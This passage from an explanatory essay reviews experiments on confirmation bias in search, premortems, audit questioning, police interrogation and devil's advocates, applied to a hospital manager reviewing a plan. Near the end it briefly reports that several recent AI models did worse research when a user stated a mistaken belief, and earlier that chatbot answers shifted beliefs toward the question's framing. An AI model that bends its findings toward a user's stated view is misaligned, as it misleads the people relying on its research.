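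Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search for opposite terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Across six topics, the two groups' beliefs then differed by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. The search results caused the difference, not the wording of the terms. When the researchers secretly showed everyone the same results about caffeine, the assigned term had no detectable effect on their beliefs.

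Answers from ChatGPT, using the now very old GPT-3.5, also moved people's beliefs in the direction of the question, even though the answers acknowledged the other side. The beliefs also affected what people did. Of 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those who had searched for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

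The next studies tested remedies. The table gives average beliefs on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers mean a more favourable view of caffeine or of how thinking abilities change with age.

| Study | People | Remedy | Without the remedy | With the remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 130 | A second search about caffeine | Correlation of 0.58 between starting and final beliefs | Correlation of 0.73 |
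| 7 | 431 | Considering the opposite search term before searching | 5.16 after searching for benefits, 3.49 after risks | 4.76 after benefits, 3.89 after risks |
| 8b | 770 | Results covering both sides of ageing and thinking | 3.28 | 3.88 |
| 9a | 193 | Broader results about caffeine mixed with the person's own | 4.22 | 4.72 |
| 9b | 793 | A chatbot that gives broad answers about ageing and thinking | 3.40 | 3.98 |

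A second search didn't reduce the influence of people's starting beliefs. If anything, the correlation was higher, though the difference could be due to chance. Letting the manager ask more questions may similarly do little if the same belief shapes each one.

The prompt in Study 7 asked people to consider how their beliefs might have differed if they had used the opposite search term. When they did this before searching, the gap between the groups fell from 1.67 points to 0.87. Removing about half of the effect is a good result for one question, but people's conclusions still depended on a search term that the researchers had chosen at random.

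In Studies 8 and 9, people typed their own search terms and the system broadened the results. In Study 9a, for example, it alternated results for the person's term with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". People's beliefs changed, and they rated the broader results as just as useful and relevant. In another study, 84% of 101 people said they would be interested in a button for searching broadly.

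Leung and Urminsky conclude that changing the system works better than prompting the user, but their figures give this limited support. The prompt moved each group's average belief about caffeine by 0.40 points, while mixing in broader results moved it by 0.50. Those figures come from separate studies with different designs, and no study compared the two remedies directly. Broader results do have a practical advantage, because users don't have to remember to consider anything.

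The studies measured what people believed, not whether they were right, which is a bigger limitation for reviewers. If someone's opinion of caffeine rises from 4.22 to 4.72, the change doesn't show whether her new opinion is more accurate. Leung and Urminsky also note that broader search results can expose some people to more misinformation. If the error log can show whether the allergy records copied, the hospital manager doesn't need a balanced account of the question.

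She could still use the idea behind the remedy. If the hospital required every proposal to include the failures from its trial run, she would see them even if she never asked. The rule's usefulness would depend on the quality of the trial, but not on her mood or how much she wants the new system.

### Preparing before the meeting

Another way to prepare is a *premortem*, in which people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. Part of its rationale comes from *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989), which found that people gave longer explanations, with more specific events, when they treated an outcome as certain than when they treated it as possible. Whether the outcome lay in the past or the future mattered less, so the useful part of a premortem may be saying "it failed" instead of "it might fail". The study didn't test whether people had identified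 the real causes of a failure.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*, asked people to evaluate a plan for handling a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence more than other methods did, such as listing the plan's advantages and disadvantages. This is one of the few experiments on remedies that used an actual plan. But lower confidence is an improvement only if people were already overconfident. People who imagine a plan failing might lose confidence even in an excellent one, because disasters are easy to picture.

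After a premortem, the manager still has to turn an imagined failure, such as "the pharmacy couldn't see the allergies on Monday", into a question, such as "who checked the pharmacy's records in the trial?", and then ask it.

Liu's experiment in *Enhancing the quality of the audit enquiry process* tested questioning more directly. The 115 participants, who had at least six months' auditing experience, had to collect evidence by asking a client questions. Liu gave some of them instructions meant to make them plan their questioning, some a specific goal, some both, and some neither. A separate group received a list, based on professional practice, of matters to consider before questioning a client.

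Liu developed a five-category measure of how rigorous an auditor's questioning process was. Auditors who received the planning instructions developed a better process. The list had a similar effect overall. The goal had no effect, whether or not auditors also received the planning instructions.

A plausible reason is that planning instructions and lists help people work out what to do, while a goal only specifies what to achieve. If so, "spend ten minutes planning what you need to find out" would help the hospital manager more than "make sure you uncover any problems". However, Liu's results cover how well auditors conducted their questioning, not how many errors they found or what they concluded about the accounts. Real auditors may also skip the planning when they are short of time.

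### Taking the questions from somebody else

The remaining remedies leave less of the questioning to the reviewer. *The Presumption of Guilt in Suspect Interrogations* (Lidén, Gräns and Juslin, 2018) tested two of them with police officers: having different people make the decision and ask the questions, and supplying the questions in advance.

In the first experiment, 60 Swedish police officers read 12 deliberately ambiguous cases. In some cases they decided themselves whether to apprehend the suspect, and in others they learned what a colleague or prosecutor had decided. They then wrote six questions for the suspect and rated how trustworthy his denial or confession was. Judges rated how far the questions presumed guilt. Both ratings used a scale from 1 to 7.

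| Who made the decision | Presumption of guilt if apprehended | Presumption of guilt if not | Trust if apprehended | Trust if not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The officer | 5.30 | 4.22 | 2.83 | 3.66 |
| A colleague | 5.17 | 4.47 | 3.22 | 3.30 |
| A prosecutor | 5.22 | 4.57 | 3.22 | 2.96 |

Officers asked apprehended suspects more questions that presumed guilt, no matter who had made the decision to apprehend. The difference was largest when the officers had decided themselves, but the direct comparisons between decision-makers weren't statistically clear. A different questioner who knew the decision would therefore still show much of the bias.

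The trust ratings differed more. Officers trusted suspects more when they, rather than a prosecutor, had chosen not to apprehend them (3.66 compared with 2.96). Officers who had made that choice resemble a reviewer who has let a plan through one stage and now finds the proposer's answers convincing. In a repeat of the experiment with sixty students, the difference was in the same direction but smaller (3.78 compared with 3.39), and could have been due to chance.

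This gives the hospital some reason to have someone who hasn't already backed the plan ask the final questions. It would be better still if that person didn't know who had backed it, but Lidén and colleagues didn't test this because they thought police officers could hardly keep such a decision secret from each other.

Supplying the questions had a more noticeable effect. The officers also chose six questions from a list of 12, half of them presuming guilt and half neutral. Their choices did not clearly depend on whether the suspect had been apprehended. Because the officers always wrote their own questions first, a third experiment gave 60 psychology students either the list or a blank page.

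Students who wrote their own questions scored an average of 4.07 out of 6 for presuming guilt, compared with 2.34 for those who used the list. Lidén and colleagues describe the difference as large, but the two scores aren't comparable, because six completely neutral questions would score 3 if a student wrote them and 0 if a student chose them from the list.

A fairer comparison is how much each group's questions changed with the decision. When students had made the decision themselves, those writing questions scored 4.53 if they had apprehended the suspect and 3.63 if they hadn't. Those using the list scored 2.29 and 2.20. So the list seems to have stopped the decision from influencing the questions.

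The researchers think this happened because choosing questions takes less mental effort than writing them, which leaves people more capacity to notice bias. Using the list did take less time, averaging 45 minutes compared with 1 hour 49 minutes without it. But the list also limited what people could ask, which alone may explain the result. A list can also spread poor questions, as it did among Burchell's students.

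To help a reviewer who wants to approve a proposal, the list would need questions that probe for faults as well as neutral ones, and room for follow-up questions. Lidén's cases had no correct answers, so the experiments couldn't show whether using the list would make judgments of guilt more accurate.

An organisation can appoint a *devil's advocate* to argue against a plan, whatever that person really thinks. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, compared this with genuine disagreement among 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. Some groups agreed at the start and others didn't, and some used a devil's advocate. Genuine disagreement did more to prevent groups from favouring information that supported their initial preference.

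Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) similarly found in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* that people who really disagreed stimulated better thinking in their groups than people playing devil's advocate. One possible reason is that everyone knows a devil's advocate will stop objecting when the exercise ends, while a genuine dissenter has to be persuaded. The hospital can invite the nurse who already thinks the weekend is too short, instead of asking a supporter to pretend to disagree.

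Neither experiment shows that dissent leads a reviewer to approve fewer flawed plans. A genuine dissenter can also be wrong, and may have her own reasons to oppose a plan.

The hospital could also ask an AI system to draft the critical questions, which would cost almost nothing. The manager should not tell the system that she likes the plan, since Xiao and Yu found that several recent models did worse research when the user mentioned a mistaken belief. Even then, she would choose which questions to use and could drop the uncomfortable ones.

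### How harder questions can lead to worse decisions

A remedy can lead people to reject more flawed plans without making them any better at telling flawed plans from sound ones. Suppose the manager reviews 100 proposals, 70 sound and 30 flawed, and the hospital tries two remedies. One leads her to ask for evidence such as error logs, and the other just makes her more suspicious. The figures are invented. The last two columns count rejecting a sound plan as one unit of harm.

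| What the manager does | Flawed plans rejected, out of 30 | Sound plans rejected, out of 70 | Harm if approving a flawed plan is equally bad | Harm if it is five times as bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews as usual | 6 | 4 | 28 | 124 |
| Asks for better evidence | 18 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Becomes more suspicious | 18 | 20 | 32 | 80 |
| Rejects everything | 30 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The two remedies would look equally good in an experiment that included only flawed plans, because each triples the number of flawed plans she rejects. But suspicion also makes her reject 16 more sound plans. If rejecting a sound plan is as bad as accepting a flawed one, she would have done better without suspicion.

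If approving a flawed plan is five times as bad as rejecting a sound one, suspicion reduces the harm from 124 to 80. But she could reduce it to 70 by rejecting every plan without asking any questions, so her reviews are worth holding only if they give her better evidence.

Researchers would have to try a remedy on both sound and flawed plans, and count the mistakes people made with each, to tell which of the two it has produced. The premortem experiment measured confidence in a single plan, so its result fits either row. Considering the opposite reduced bias in Lord and colleagues' experiments, but less bias could mean fewer mistakes of one kind and more of the other. Counting hard questions has the same weakness, since a manager can ask "How many records were damaged?" whether she wants to know or has already decided to say no.
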